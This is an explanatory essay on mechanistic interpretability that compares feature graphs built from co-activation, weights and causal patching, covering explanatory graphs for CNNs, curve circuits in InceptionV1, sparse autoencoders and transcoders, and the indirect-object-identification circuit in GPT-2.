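# Representing a Neural Network's Internal Knowledge as a Graph of Features

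## Features, nodes and three kinds of edge

A feature graph is a diagram of what happens inside a trained neural network. Its nodes represent features, which are things the network detects or computes, such as a curve in an image, a Polish surname in a text, or the fact that the next word should begin with D. Its edges represent relations between features. Researchers have drawn such graphs for image classifiers since 2017 and, more recently, for large language models. Most of this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) compares to trying to turn a compiled program back into readable source code.

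A feature graph looks a little like a knowledge graph such as Wikidata, which links people, places and things by facts about them. But a feature graph describes the inside of one model and does not directly describe the world, as Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) point out in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*. Two feature graphs can also look identical and mean different things, because an edge may record that two features tend to appear together, that a weight connects them, or that changing one changes the other.

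### The parts of a network

A neural network performs a calculation on lists of numbers using layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation, which measures how strongly the neuron responds to the input. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the activations change with every input.

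In a convolutional network, a standard design for classifying images, the neurons are filters. A filter applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so its output is a map of where some pattern occurs. Filters in the first layer mostly respond to colour contrasts or to edges at a particular orientation, and filters a few layers later respond to curves.

Language models use a design called the transformer, which cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. That vector begins the token's residual stream, a running sum to which every later layer adds its output. Attention layers move information from one token to another. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers are blocks of ordinary neurons that process each token separately. At the end, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary,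 which give the probabilities for the next token.

Because each layer adds to the stream, we can calculate the direct connection from one component to a much later one by multiplying the weights the first uses to write to the stream by the weights the second uses to read from it. Elhage and colleagues call this product a virtual weight. They also note that the stream is crowded, since halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to 1.

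An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head does two separable jobs. Its query-key part compares the current token with earlier ones and sets how much attention each receives. Its output-value part determines what the head copies from a token that receives attention. For example, a tokenizer often stores "Ralph" as a single token when there is a space in front, but splits it into "R" and "alph" when there isn't. In small models, the 2021 paper found heads whose query-key part attends from the fragment "R" back to an earlier whole "Ralph", and whose output-value part then raises the score of "alph".

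Because of this separation, a researcher can record the attention pattern on a first run, hold it fixed on a second, and study only the copying, which is then linear. Many later graphs depend on this method, so they show what a head moved but not why it attended where it did.

### What counts as a node

A feature is a direction or unit inside a network that becomes active when the input or the coming output has some recognizable property. This definition is loose, but researchers have not found a precise one. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and declined to commit to any of them.

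A single neuron can sometimes serve as a node, but often one neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition: a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. The 2022 paper demonstrated this in a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were rarely active, it represented more of them, in overlapping directions. Overlap makes one active feature look like faint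 activity in its neighbours, but ReLU can filter out much of that noise if few features are active at once. Superposition may not be the whole explanation. Bricken and colleagues worked through a case with one neuron and four mutually exclusive features, where the network's prediction error was lower when the neuron fired for two features (about 0.7) than when it fired for only one (about 0.8).

A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that researchers train to pull overlapping features apart. It approximates an activation vector x as a sum:

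x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Each d is a learned direction, each f(x) measures how strongly the corresponding feature is active, and b is a constant. The training penalizes both reconstruction error and total activation, so nearly all of the f values are zero on any one input. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors.

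The sum never matches x exactly. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) keeps what the dictionary failed to reconstruct in the graph as an error term, and later graphs represent it with error nodes. These nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one.

Sparse autoencoders describe what is present at one point in the network. They are less good at describing a step from one point to the next, because a feature before an MLP layer affects a feature after it through a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder addresses this by predicting the MLP layer's output from its input through a wide set of sparsely active features. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector, which is what it adds to the output. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski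 and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. In a blind comparison, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder. Transcoders have since grown, and those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features per layer. The best-known graphs of 2025 use a cross-layer variant, whose features also write to later layers.

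Researchers have not settled which units make the best nodes. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) reported that transcoders clearly beat raw neurons on reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability scores. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many features in 13 public transcoders were near-copies of single neurons. These near-copies supplied roughly half of the feature activity in late layers, and the remaining features varied more between training runs. Keeping only the most active neurons and adding a small trained correction matched the original model's predictions better than the transcoders did, but reconstructed the layer's output less well.

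Transcoder features still clearly outperformed neurons on narrow concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski checked whether the best-matching unit fired on the phrase. The transcoder feature did so for 75.6% of phrases and the neuron for almost none. So a node in a transcoder graph may be equivalent to a neuron, may represent something no neuron represents cleanly, or may be a direction that a second training run would not have found.

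### What an edge can mean

Neuroscientists faced the same ambiguity about brain connections and gave the different meanings separate names. *Connectivity Analysis in EEG Data* describes structural connectivity as the physical wiring of fibre pathways. *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling* (Friston, Moran and Seth, 2013) defines functional connectivity as statistical dependence between two neuronal systems, whatever its cause, and effective connectivity as the influence one system exerts over another. These distinctions also work well for artificial networks, where, unlike in brains, researchers can read every weight and alter any activation.

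A statistical edge joins features that are active on the same inputs. Winnicki and colleagues built such a graph by running a language model on a biology textbook. They scored each pair of features by dividing the number of sentences in which both were active by the number in which at least one was. These edges have no direction and can be computed without knowing the model's weights.

A structural edge joins two features connected by a weight. *Zoom In* (2020) argued for reading algorithms directly from the weights between neurons in image networks. In a transformer, the virtual weight between two features plays the same role.

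A causal edge means that changing one feature changes the other. The direct test is ablation, which removes a feature or sets it to a neutral value and measures the effect downstream. Testing every pair this way takes a lot of compute, so many graphs estimate the effect with an attribution, which is the source feature's activation multiplied by its weight to the target. Ameisen and colleagues treat the resulting edges as hypotheses and check them by perturbing features in the original model.

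More than one kind of edge can connect the same set of nodes. Winnicki and colleagues drew a second graph over the same biology features, linking features in one layer to features in the next through a transcoder. This graph includes an edge only if there is a pathway in the weights and evidence that the features along it were active on the chosen sentence.

### A toy network where the edges disagree

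Suppose each input feature is either off (0) or on (1), and three later features follow these rules:

- T = ReLU(2A + 0·B)
- N = ReLU(1 − 3K)
- H = ReLU(1.5G + 2M − 1.8)

In the data, A and B are always on together, while G and M are never on together.

| Pair | Active together? | Weight | Effect of removing the first feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and T | always | 2 | T falls from 2 to 0 |
| B and T | always | 0 | none |
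| K and N | never | −3 | N rises from 0 to 1 |
| G and H | never | 1.5 | none |

A co-activation graph draws the edge from B to T as thick as the edge from A to T. But B has a weight of zero, and T stays at 2 without it. B only activates alongside A, the real cause. This is a practical problem. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists co-activation and redundancy among the causes of spurious relations between sparse autoencoder features.

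The co-activation graph has the opposite error for K and N. It shows no edge between them, although K is the only thing that controls N. When K is on, the sum is 1 − 3 = −2 and ReLU turns it into zero, so the two are never active together. A better statistic would detect this relationship. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) fits a model that gives each pair of features a coupling after accounting for all the others, and features that exclude each other get strongly negative couplings. But a negative coupling would not show whether K suppresses N, N suppresses K, or something else drives both.

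The weight between G and H is misleading. G alone brings the sum to 1.5 − 1.8 = −0.3, so H stays at zero, while M alone brings H to 0.2. Removing G changes nothing on any input in the data, even though its weight is three quarters the size of M's. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained a small network on two groups of features that never occur together. The weights between the groups varied more than those within them, and some were very large and negative.

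Whether the edge from G to H is causally empty depends on the intervention. If an experimenter forces G on while M is on, a combination that never occurs in the data, H rises from 0.2 to 1.7. This large causal edge appears only if the experimenter switches features on as well as removing them. Any claim about a causal edge must therefore specify which changes it covers, and on which inputs.

### One input or all inputs

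Some graphs describe a single input, such as one sentence, and others are meant to hold for every input. Transcoders make the relation between the two easy to state. Leaving aside effects that pass through attention heads, Dunefsky and colleagues show that the contribution of an earlier feature to a later one on the same token is

(activation of the earlier feature) × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

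The activation depends on the input, but the dot product, called the virtual weight, does not. A graph for one input uses the activation times the virtual weight, and a graph for all inputs starts from the virtual weight alone. In the toy network, when A and B are both on, A contributes 1 × 2 = 2 to T and B contributes 1 × 0 = 0.

The difference matters when someone wants to generalize. Suppose an experiment on one sentence shows that a feature for Polish surnames switches on some later feature. English surnames might switch it on too, and in other sentences the Polish feature might fire while the later one stays off. Dunefsky and colleagues use this example to show why one input is not enough. Using only fixed weights and no input text, they also calculated how strongly each token in the vocabulary would directly feed one feature in GPT-2 small. The top tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and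 "kowski", which pointed to Polish surnames.

Both kinds of graph have limitations that appear in the toy network. When K is on, N is zero, so a graph that lists only active features has no node for N and omits K's suppression of it. A graph of all the weights includes the edge from K to N, but it also includes the idle connection from G to H. Real networks have many such idle connections, called interference weights, because their features share too few dimensions. Keeping only the weights between features that fire together would remove both edges, since neither pair is ever active together. Ameisen and colleagues similarly warn that in real models, filters based on co-occurrence miss important inhibitory weights.

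Three questions therefore apply to any feature graph, whatever its edges mean. The first is what the graph leaves out, which may include inactive features like N and the computation behind error nodes. The second is how anyone would know what is missing, given that a transcoder can reproduce a layer's output by a different mechanism from the layer's own. The third is whether the method still works on a large model, where the dictionary may hold tens of millions of features and a short prompt can produce millions of edges.

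## Graphs of image classifiers from co-activation and from weights

Researchers drew the first large feature graphs for image classifiers. Some recorded which patterns appeared together inside a network across many photographs, and drew an edge between patterns that regularly co-occurred. Others used the weights between neurons as edges. Both groups studied ordinary convolutional networks, which allows a fairly direct comparison of co-activation edges with weight edges.

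### The explanatory graph

*Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2018; preprint 2017) introduced the explanatory graph for convolutional neural networks (CNNs). *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) gave a longer account, and a further extension followed in 2020.

Zhang and colleagues noted that a filter in a late layer often responds to several parts of an object. In their example, one filter's output map has peaks at both the head and the neck of a horse. Other peaks may come from the background or from textures. A graph with one node per filter would merge all of these, so they wanted a separate node for each part, and they wanted to find the parts without anyone labelling them in the training images.

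The method uses geometry to identify which peaks mark real parts of the animal. If a peak marks a real part, other filters probably respond to neighbouring parts, and their distance from the peak should be about the same in every picture. A horse's ear can appear anywhere in a photograph, but it stays in roughly the same place relative to the face. A peak caused by a patch of grass has no such regular neighbour. Each node in the graph is therefore a "part pattern" belonging to one filter, and each edge connects a node to a pattern in the layer above that tends to be active on the same images at a stable displacement.

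To find these patterns, the method treats a filter's output map as a collection of points. A unit with activation f contributes points at its position in proportion to max(f, 0), so stronger activations count for more. The method then fits a mixture model, which assumes that each point came from either one of the filter's N part patterns or a dummy component that absorbs noise. Each of these sources has the same prior probability, 1/(N + 1).

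The chance that part pattern V produces a point at position p depends on V's parents, which are M patterns in the layer above. The method has already located these parents in the image:

P(p | V) ∝ [ G(p; p₁ + d₁, σ₁²) × … × G(p; p_M + d_M, σ_M²) ]^(1/M)

G is a Gaussian (a bell curve) with the given centre and variance. p₁ is the first parent's position in this image, and d₁ is the usual displacement from that parent to V. The exponent 1/M averages the parents' influence, so having more parents doesn't by itself make the curve narrower. The dummy component has the same low density everywhere.

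Suppose, in one dimension, that V has two parents at positions 100 and 130, with displacements of −20 and −46. Adding each displacement to its parent's position gives 80 and 84 as estimates of V's position. If the two estimates have equal variances, the combined curve peaks at 82. A peak at 83 in the filter's map then probably belongs to V, while a peak at 150 probably belongs to another pattern or to the dummy.

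The learning runs from the top layer down. Patterns in the top layer have no real parents, so each is a Gaussian around a fixed point in the image. This is workable because the researchers cropped every image to the object. For each lower layer, the algorithm starts from random positions and repeats two steps 20 times:

1. It calculates how much of each point every pattern accounts for, and shifts each pattern's typical position to fit its share of the points better. This is a version of expectation-maximization, a standard way of fitting mixture models.
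2. It searches the layer above for the M = 15 parents that make the observed maps most probable, choosing them greedily.

The displacement on an edge is the difference between the typical positions of the two patterns. To find a pattern in a new image, the method picks the unit in that filter's map with the highest product of activation and P(p | V).

The resulting graphs are large. For VGG-16, a standard classifier with 13 convolutional layers, Zhang and colleagues used four of the later layers and split each filter into 40 patterns in the lower two and 20 in the upper two. With 512 filters per layer, that comes to about 61,000 nodes. Their drawing of one graph shows only 1% of the nodes, with 10% of their edges. Each graph covered a single kind of animal, because they had fine-tuned the network to distinguish that animal from background images. They later built a graph for a network that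 classified six kinds of animal, and the nodes in that graph usually represented parts that several animals share.

### How well the nodes track parts

If a node always responds to the same part, its distance from landmarks such as the head, back and tail should vary little between images. Zhang and colleagues measured this variation with a score called location instability. They divided a node's distance to each landmark by the length of the image diagonal, took the standard deviation across images, and averaged over the three landmarks. On bird photographs, the nodes for VGG-16 scored 0.0638, against 0.1398 for raw filters. The nodes were also more stable than raw filters in two residual networks (about 0.085 against 0.134) and in the encoder of an image-generating network (0.1066 against 0.1944).

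Part of this advantage may come from the scoring rule. A raw filter's position is where it activates most strongly in the image, while a node's position also depends on P(p | V), which keeps it close to where its parents predict it. In a set of cropped bird photographs, a node that stayed near the same spot in every crop might look stable without tracking a part very well. As a second check, human raters counted how many of a node's highest-scoring image regions contained the same part, and by this measure the nodes were purer than the filters.

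The other main test used the nodes to locate an animal's head, given only three labelled examples. Zhang and colleagues added an And-Or graph, in which Or nodes select between alternatives and And nodes combine components. The top Or node represents the head. Below it are three And nodes, one for each labelled example, which serve as templates for different appearances or poses. Each template collects part patterns that score highly near the labelled head. In a new image, each part pattern estimates where the head is, the template averages these estimates, and the top node selects the template with the highest total score.

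The table gives the normalized distance between predicted and true positions, where lower is better. The methods in both And-Or columns use this kind of structure, but the supervised one used part labels to choose its patterns.

| Dataset | Best other method | And-Or graph, supervised patterns | And-Or graph, explanatory graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200-2011 (birds) | 0.2333 | 0.0915 | 0.0862 |
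| VOC Part (six animals) | 0.244 | 0.1767 | 0.1765 |
| ILSVRC Animal-Part | 0.184 | 0.1344 | 0.1250 |

The explanatory graph clearly beat the older methods on average, but the supervised And-Or graph beat them by almost as much. So most of the improvement seems to come from combining many of the network's patterns in an And-Or graph. The explanatory graph's own contribution was to find patterns at least as good as the supervised ones without part labels. I think that result is useful, but smaller than the comparison with the older methods suggests.

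The method also had some failures that the averages don't show. On cows in VOC Part, its error was 0.258, compared with 0.220 for a method that selected individual filters. On hippos in the third dataset, its error was 0.151, compared with 0.140 for a simple linear classifier. On a stricter measure, which requires the predicted box to overlap substantially with the true one, it succeeded on only 20.3% of VOC Part images, compared with 15.5% for the best other method. Zhang and colleagues point out that their method located the centre of a part and did not model its size carefully.

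### What the co-activation edges leave open

These results support the claim that many nodes correspond to consistent object parts. They provide much less evidence about the edges, because none of the tests measured whether the classifier uses the relation that an edge records.

The learning procedure uses the activation maps of one layer and the positions of patterns in the layer above, but not the weights between the layers. A researcher could therefore take the lower layer from one network and the upper layer from another, run both networks on the same horse photographs, and still get edges between ears and faces, even though no signal passes between the networks. The regular position of horses' ears relative to their faces is enough to produce these edges.

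The direction of the edges in the explanatory graph can also mislead readers. The classifier computes from lower layers to higher ones, but the graph uses patterns in higher layers to help locate patterns in lower ones. An edge from a face pattern to an ear pattern is therefore a rule for finding the ear once the face has been found, not a step in the classifier's computation.

Zhang and colleagues wrote that the graph "only encodes major part patterns" and is not a lossless compression of the network. In one experiment, they kept the activations assigned to the top-scoring 10% of patterns, set the others to zero, and used a separate network to turn the filtered activations back into a picture. The pictures kept the animal's general appearance but lost the background and small details.

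They could have passed the same filtered activations through the rest of the classifier to see whether it still recognized the animal. The 2020 version explains that they tested localization instead because they expected the graph to do worse than the original network at recognition. The graph keeps activations that look like parts, while the classifier's final layers also use textures and other information. The graph therefore has no nodes for some activations that matter to the classifier's decision. The 2020 version also varied the number of parents per node, but again tested only how well the graph found parts. Fifteen parents usually gave better overlap with the true part, and 25 gave smaller distance errors.

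### Reading a circuit from its weights

In March 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published *Zoom In*, an essay on InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies ImageNet photographs. Their graphs used the network's weights as edges. Because each neuron is a filter, the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. Activity in the earlier neuron at a given position excites the later neuron if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

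A weight is hard to interpret unless we know what the neurons at both ends respond to. Olah's slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, compared the problem to reading code without the definitions of variables like "is_curve" and "is_dog", and proposed understanding the neurons first and the weights second. Much of the early work therefore went into checking that particular neurons responded to what their names described.

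The best-studied examples are ten neurons in a layer called mixed3b, each responding to curves at a particular orientation. *Curve Detectors*, a companion article, examined one of them, 3b:379, in detail. Many of the photographs that activated it most strongly were of clocks, so a purely statistical description could have labelled it a clock detector. To see which part of a photograph was responsible, the researchers multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight to 3b:379. Because the neuron's input is a weighted sum, these products break it down exactly. They showed that the curved edges in the image were responsible.

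The researchers also used feature visualization, which adjusts an image step by step to make a neuron fire as strongly as possible. For these neurons it kept producing curves, even when they pushed it to produce varied images. Curves drawn by a computer program also made the neurons fire, and some raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs.

Neuron 3b:379 does detect curves, but not very robustly. Nick Cammarata, one of the authors, labelled more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to them. The patches that activated it strongly were reliably curves, but clear and imperfect curves together accounted for only 55% of its total response. *Curve Detectors* attributes the remainder to labelling errors and noisy images, and the breakdowns did reveal faint curves that Cammarata had missed. Tiny changes to a drawn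 curve's orientation or radius could also move the activation by several standard deviations.

Once the neurons were identified, their weights could be interpreted. For example, a 5 × 5 grid of weights connects an early, simpler curve detector to one in mixed3b with the same orientation. The positive weights in this grid trace out a curve. Each short stretch of a large curve looks like a small curve or line running in the same direction, and the later neuron adds up the evidence for these pieces. Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path. The whole arrangement rotates with each curve detector's preferred orientation, so someone who understands one detector understands much of the other nine.

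This account makes two simplifications. InceptionV1 computes many of these connections in two stages with a ReLU in between, but *Zoom In* multiplies the stages together as if the ReLU were absent. The essay also acknowledges a long tail of smaller weights whose role was not understood.

### Writing the weights by hand

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their understanding of the curve-detection algorithm by writing it themselves. They used a small Python program to set the weights of a network without any training. The network has hundreds of neurons across five layers and about 50,000 parameters. Edge filters feed simple line detectors, which feed better line detectors and early curve detectors, which in turn feed the final curve detectors.

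They then showed drawn curves to both sets of neurons. The hand-written detectors responded approximately like the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations, but were less robust to colours and textures.

This is a demanding test of an explanation, and I'm not aware of anything comparable for the explanatory graph. The displacement between an ear and a face does not specify a calculation, so nobody could build a working ear detector from it. The test shows that the described algorithm is sufficient to detect simple drawn curves, but it does not rule out a role for the connections left out of the description. The weaker handling of colour and texture suggests that some of them do useful work.

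*Zoom In* also describes circuits for more complicated objects. One spans four layers and recognizes dogs' heads. It has separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, and each pathway inhibits the other. A later neuron receives positive weights from both, so it responds to a head facing either way. The weights in these pathways excite the next neuron only when the head is on the correct side of the neck, so the pathways don't just check for eyes, fur and a snout anywhere in the area, a cruder method that *Zoom In* notes the network could have used. The network also has more direct routes from eyes and fur to the later head detectors, so the two pathways are not the whole mechanism.

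Olah reported that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks, in a related part of the network, caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This result supports the interpretation of the circuit by tying the detector to the final classification, which reading the weights cannot do.

### What each kind of edge supports

An edge in an explanatory graph helps us predict where patterns will appear in similar photographs. If we know where a horse's face is, we can guess where the network will respond to its ear. This might help locate parts even if the two patterns don't influence each other. The prediction would be unreliable on unusual images, such as a horse with its head turned sharply, and we can't use it to predict what would happen if we deleted the ear pattern from the network.

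A weight instead lets us predict the effect of changing an activation. If we raise the activation of an early curve detector by one unit at a given position and hold everything else fixed, the input to the later neuron changes by exactly the weight at that position. We can predict this without any photographs, but we need them to find out how often the earlier neuron is active, whether the change is large enough to get past the ReLU, and whether it affects the final classification. We therefore can't use weights alone to rank the graph's edges by how much they matter in practice.

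Edges based on weights can also expose a wrong label that edges based on co-activation would seem to confirm. Suppose a researcher mislabels neuron 3b:379 as a clock detector. The neuron would be active alongside features for clock hands and numerals, so a co-activation graph would seem to support the label. But the weights connect the neuron mostly to lines and smaller curves, which is evidence against it. This is one reason *Zoom In* treats circuits as evidence about features, as well as features as evidence about circuits. The essay also stresses that a claim about a circuit is falsifiable, because someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing a weight.

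Summit, a visualization tool that Hohman and colleagues published in 2019, combined activations and weights. For each ImageNet category, it collected the channels of InceptionV1 that responded most strongly across many images. It then connected them according to how much each channel contributed to channels in the next layer, calculated from the activations and the weights. Hohman and colleagues called the result an attribution graph, a name that now usually refers to a graph for a single prompt given to a language model rather than for a whole category of images. The case of two unconnected networks described above cannot arise in Summit's graphs, because a connection with zero weight contributes nothing. But the nodes were whole channels, and many channels in InceptionV1 do not have a single meaning.

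### Where polysemantic neurons stopped the work

Olah estimated in 2020 that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. They understood about 80% of the neurons in the early layers, where the curve detectors are, so they must have understood a far smaller share in the rest of the network.

The main obstacle was polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Feature visualization of the cat-and-car neuron described earlier produced cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, so it is not detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share.

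Such neurons make the graph's edges ambiguous as well as its nodes. *Zoom In* gives the example of two connected neurons with five meanings each. There are 25 possible connections between their meanings, but the network has only one set of weights for all of them. A strong positive weight might exist because one of those connections is useful, with the other 24 as side effects, and it is impossible to tell which one from the weight alone.

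A neuron in layer mixed4c of InceptionV1 detects cars by combining windows at the top of its receptive field with wheels at the bottom, and its weights are easy to read. The next layer spreads the car feature across several neurons that mainly detect dogs, which is an example of superposition. The weights leading out of those neurons serve both dogs and cars, so the circuit is harder to follow from there. Later layers can still separate the two as long as dogs and cars rarely appear together, but a researcher looking at one neuron at a time cannot.

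Zhang and colleagues had faced a similar difficulty when they split each filter into many part patterns. Their method can separate a horse's head from its neck because the two occupy different positions on the animal, but position would help less with a neuron that responds to cat faces in one photograph and cars in another. The split also exists only in the graph, because the network's next layer applies the same weights to a filter's output whether a head or a neck produced it. A researcher adding weights to the explanatory graph would therefore have to give both nodes the same ones.

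Sparse autoencoders later offered a better way to separate meanings. Gorton (2024) applied them to the early layers of InceptionV1, with dictionaries two to eight times as large as the layers. At least some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable turned out to contribute to interpretable features. The dictionaries also contained new curve detectors. *Curve Detectors* had noted gaps in the orientations that the known neurons in mixed3b covered, and some of Gorton's features filled such gaps. So even the best-understood circuit in the network had missing nodes, which researchers had overlooked because they were looking at neurons.

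An algorithm can also select the connections without anyone interpreting the neurons. Andrade (2025) pruned an image classifier separately for each output category, keeping only the connections needed to preserve that category's output. On new images, the resulting circuits averaged 47.5% accuracy, compared with 52.3% for the full network. In related work, *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* found that a median of 5% of connections was enough to reach 85% of the full network's score for a category.

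As connections were removed in that second study, the scores first rose, peaking at 188% of the full network's score with a median of 13.3% of connections left. The proposed explanation is that pruning removes inhibition between competing categories. If so, a small circuit can recognize its category very well and still be a poor description of how the full network decides, because it leaves out the competition. The share of circuitry that two categories had in common ranged from under 1% to over 99%. These circuits identify connections that are sufficient for a task, but what the remaining neurons compute still has to be worked out.

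### Co-occurrence graphs of dictionary features

Sparse autoencoders also provided better nodes for statistical graphs, such as the biology-textbook graph by Winnicki and colleagues. Autoencoder features are usually easier to name than filters, so a reader can browse such a graph by topic and see which concepts the model represents in a given field.

Even with better nodes, co-occurrence edges are ambiguous. Features for chlorophyll and sunlight might be active together because one helps activate the other, or only because both come up in textbook explanations of photosynthesis. Winnicki and colleagues' co-occurrence graph shows which features share a subject. They needed their second graph, which follows pathways through the weights, to address whether one feature helps activate another.

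More careful statistics can remove some of the misleading edges. If chlorophyll and sunlight were only active together because a third feature for photosynthesis drove both, the couplings in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* could in principle remove the edge between them. But the couplings can only account for features in the dictionary, so a common cause missing from it would still produce a coupling, as would a regularity in the text that no single feature represents. More text would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't fix these problems. To learn whether one feature affects another, a researcher still has to examine the weights or change a feature and measure what happens.

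## A circuit of attention heads in GPT-2

Attention patterns in a transformer change with every sentence, so the fixed weights alone don't show which heads pass information to which. Researchers studying language models therefore turned to causal edges. The best-known early example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which traced how GPT-2 small completes one kind of sentence. This 2019 language model is tiny by current standards, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The paper's graph has 26 of those 144 heads as nodes.

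Wang and colleagues studied a task they called indirect object identification (IOI), such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They generated prompts by putting random names, places and objects into 15 templates, and measured success with the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the other name. Across 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher in 99.3% of them.

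### What each class of heads passes on

A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and giving the one that remains. The circuit does something similar. In the table, head 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with layers and heads numbered from zero.

| Class | Heads | Attends from → to | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" → first "John" | to S-inhibition heads: this name occurred before, and where |
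| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" → first "John" | to induction heads: the word before "went" was "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" → "went" | to S-inhibition heads: the same information as duplicate-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" → second "John" | to name movers: don't attend to John |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" → "Mary" | to the output: a higher score for "Mary" |
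| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" → "Mary" | to the output: a lower score for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" → varies | to the output: the name movers' work, if someone removes the name movers |

The name movers copy whatever name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues multiplied a name's representation by a name mover's output-value weights, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. So the circuit mainly has to direct the name movers' attention to Mary.

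The S-inhibition heads (S is for subject) could do this by passing on the name "John" or by passing on the position of the first "John". To separate the two, Wang and colleagues took these heads' outputs from altered prompts, in which the name, the position or both were different, and inserted them into the original run. The resulting logit differences approximately followed

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

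P is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is inverted. T is 1 if the name signal is correct, 0 if it concerns an unrelated name and −1 if it is inverted. Inverting both signals gave −3.16, so the model favored "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary". The position signal matters more than twice as much as the name signal, so these heads work largely by indicating a position in the sentence.

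### Testing one edge by patching

Take the edge from S-inhibition head 8.6 to the name movers. The simplest test is activation patching, which replaces head 8.6's output with its output on a corrupted prompt, lets the rest of the model run and measures the change in the logit difference. But head 8.6 can affect the answer by several routes, and activation patching measures all of them together. Path patching isolates one route:

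1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a corrupted one with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". Save every activation from both runs.
2. Run the original prompt again. Give head 8.6 its output from the corrupted run and hold every other head at its original output. Record what the name movers' queries would now be. (A head's query is the part of its input that determines what it looks for.)
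3. Run the original prompt once more, replace only the name movers' queries with the recorded ones, and let everything after them respond normally.
4. Compare the new logit difference with the original. A large drop means that the edge matters.

Wang and colleagues repeated the test for every head that could feed the name movers, averaging each result over more than 200 prompt pairs. Patching heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 caused the significant drops. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The researchers built the whole graph this way, working backward from the output. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) later generalized the technique into a formalism for claims about which paths matter.

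The edges found this way depend on the corrupted prompt. The three-name prompt removes the repetition but keeps the grammar, so a component that detects that a name should come next behaves the same in both runs, and patching can't reveal it. An edge may also include computation by the MLP layers between the two heads, because step 2 recalculates those layers. The graph has no nodes for MLPs. The model still did well when Wang and colleagues removed any single MLP layer except the first, but it could no longer do the task when they removed all the MLP layers after the first.

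The graph did support a prediction about new sentences. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating Mary's name should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John gives her something, GPT-2 assigned the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence that repeated John's name instead led to errors only 0.4% of the time, so the added length was not the cause. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have thought of these prompts without the circuit.

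### Automating the search

Finding this circuit took a lot of manual work. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) divided such studies into three steps: choosing a behaviour with a dataset and a metric, choosing what counts as a node, and patching until only the important connections remain. Their algorithm, ACDC, automates the third step.

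ACDC starts with the complete graph and works from the output back to the input. At each node, it removes the incoming edges one at a time, replacing each edge's value with its value on a corrupted prompt. After each removal, it measures how far the remaining graph's predictions are from the full model's, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If removing an edge increases the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC leaves the edge out. Otherwise, it puts the edge back.

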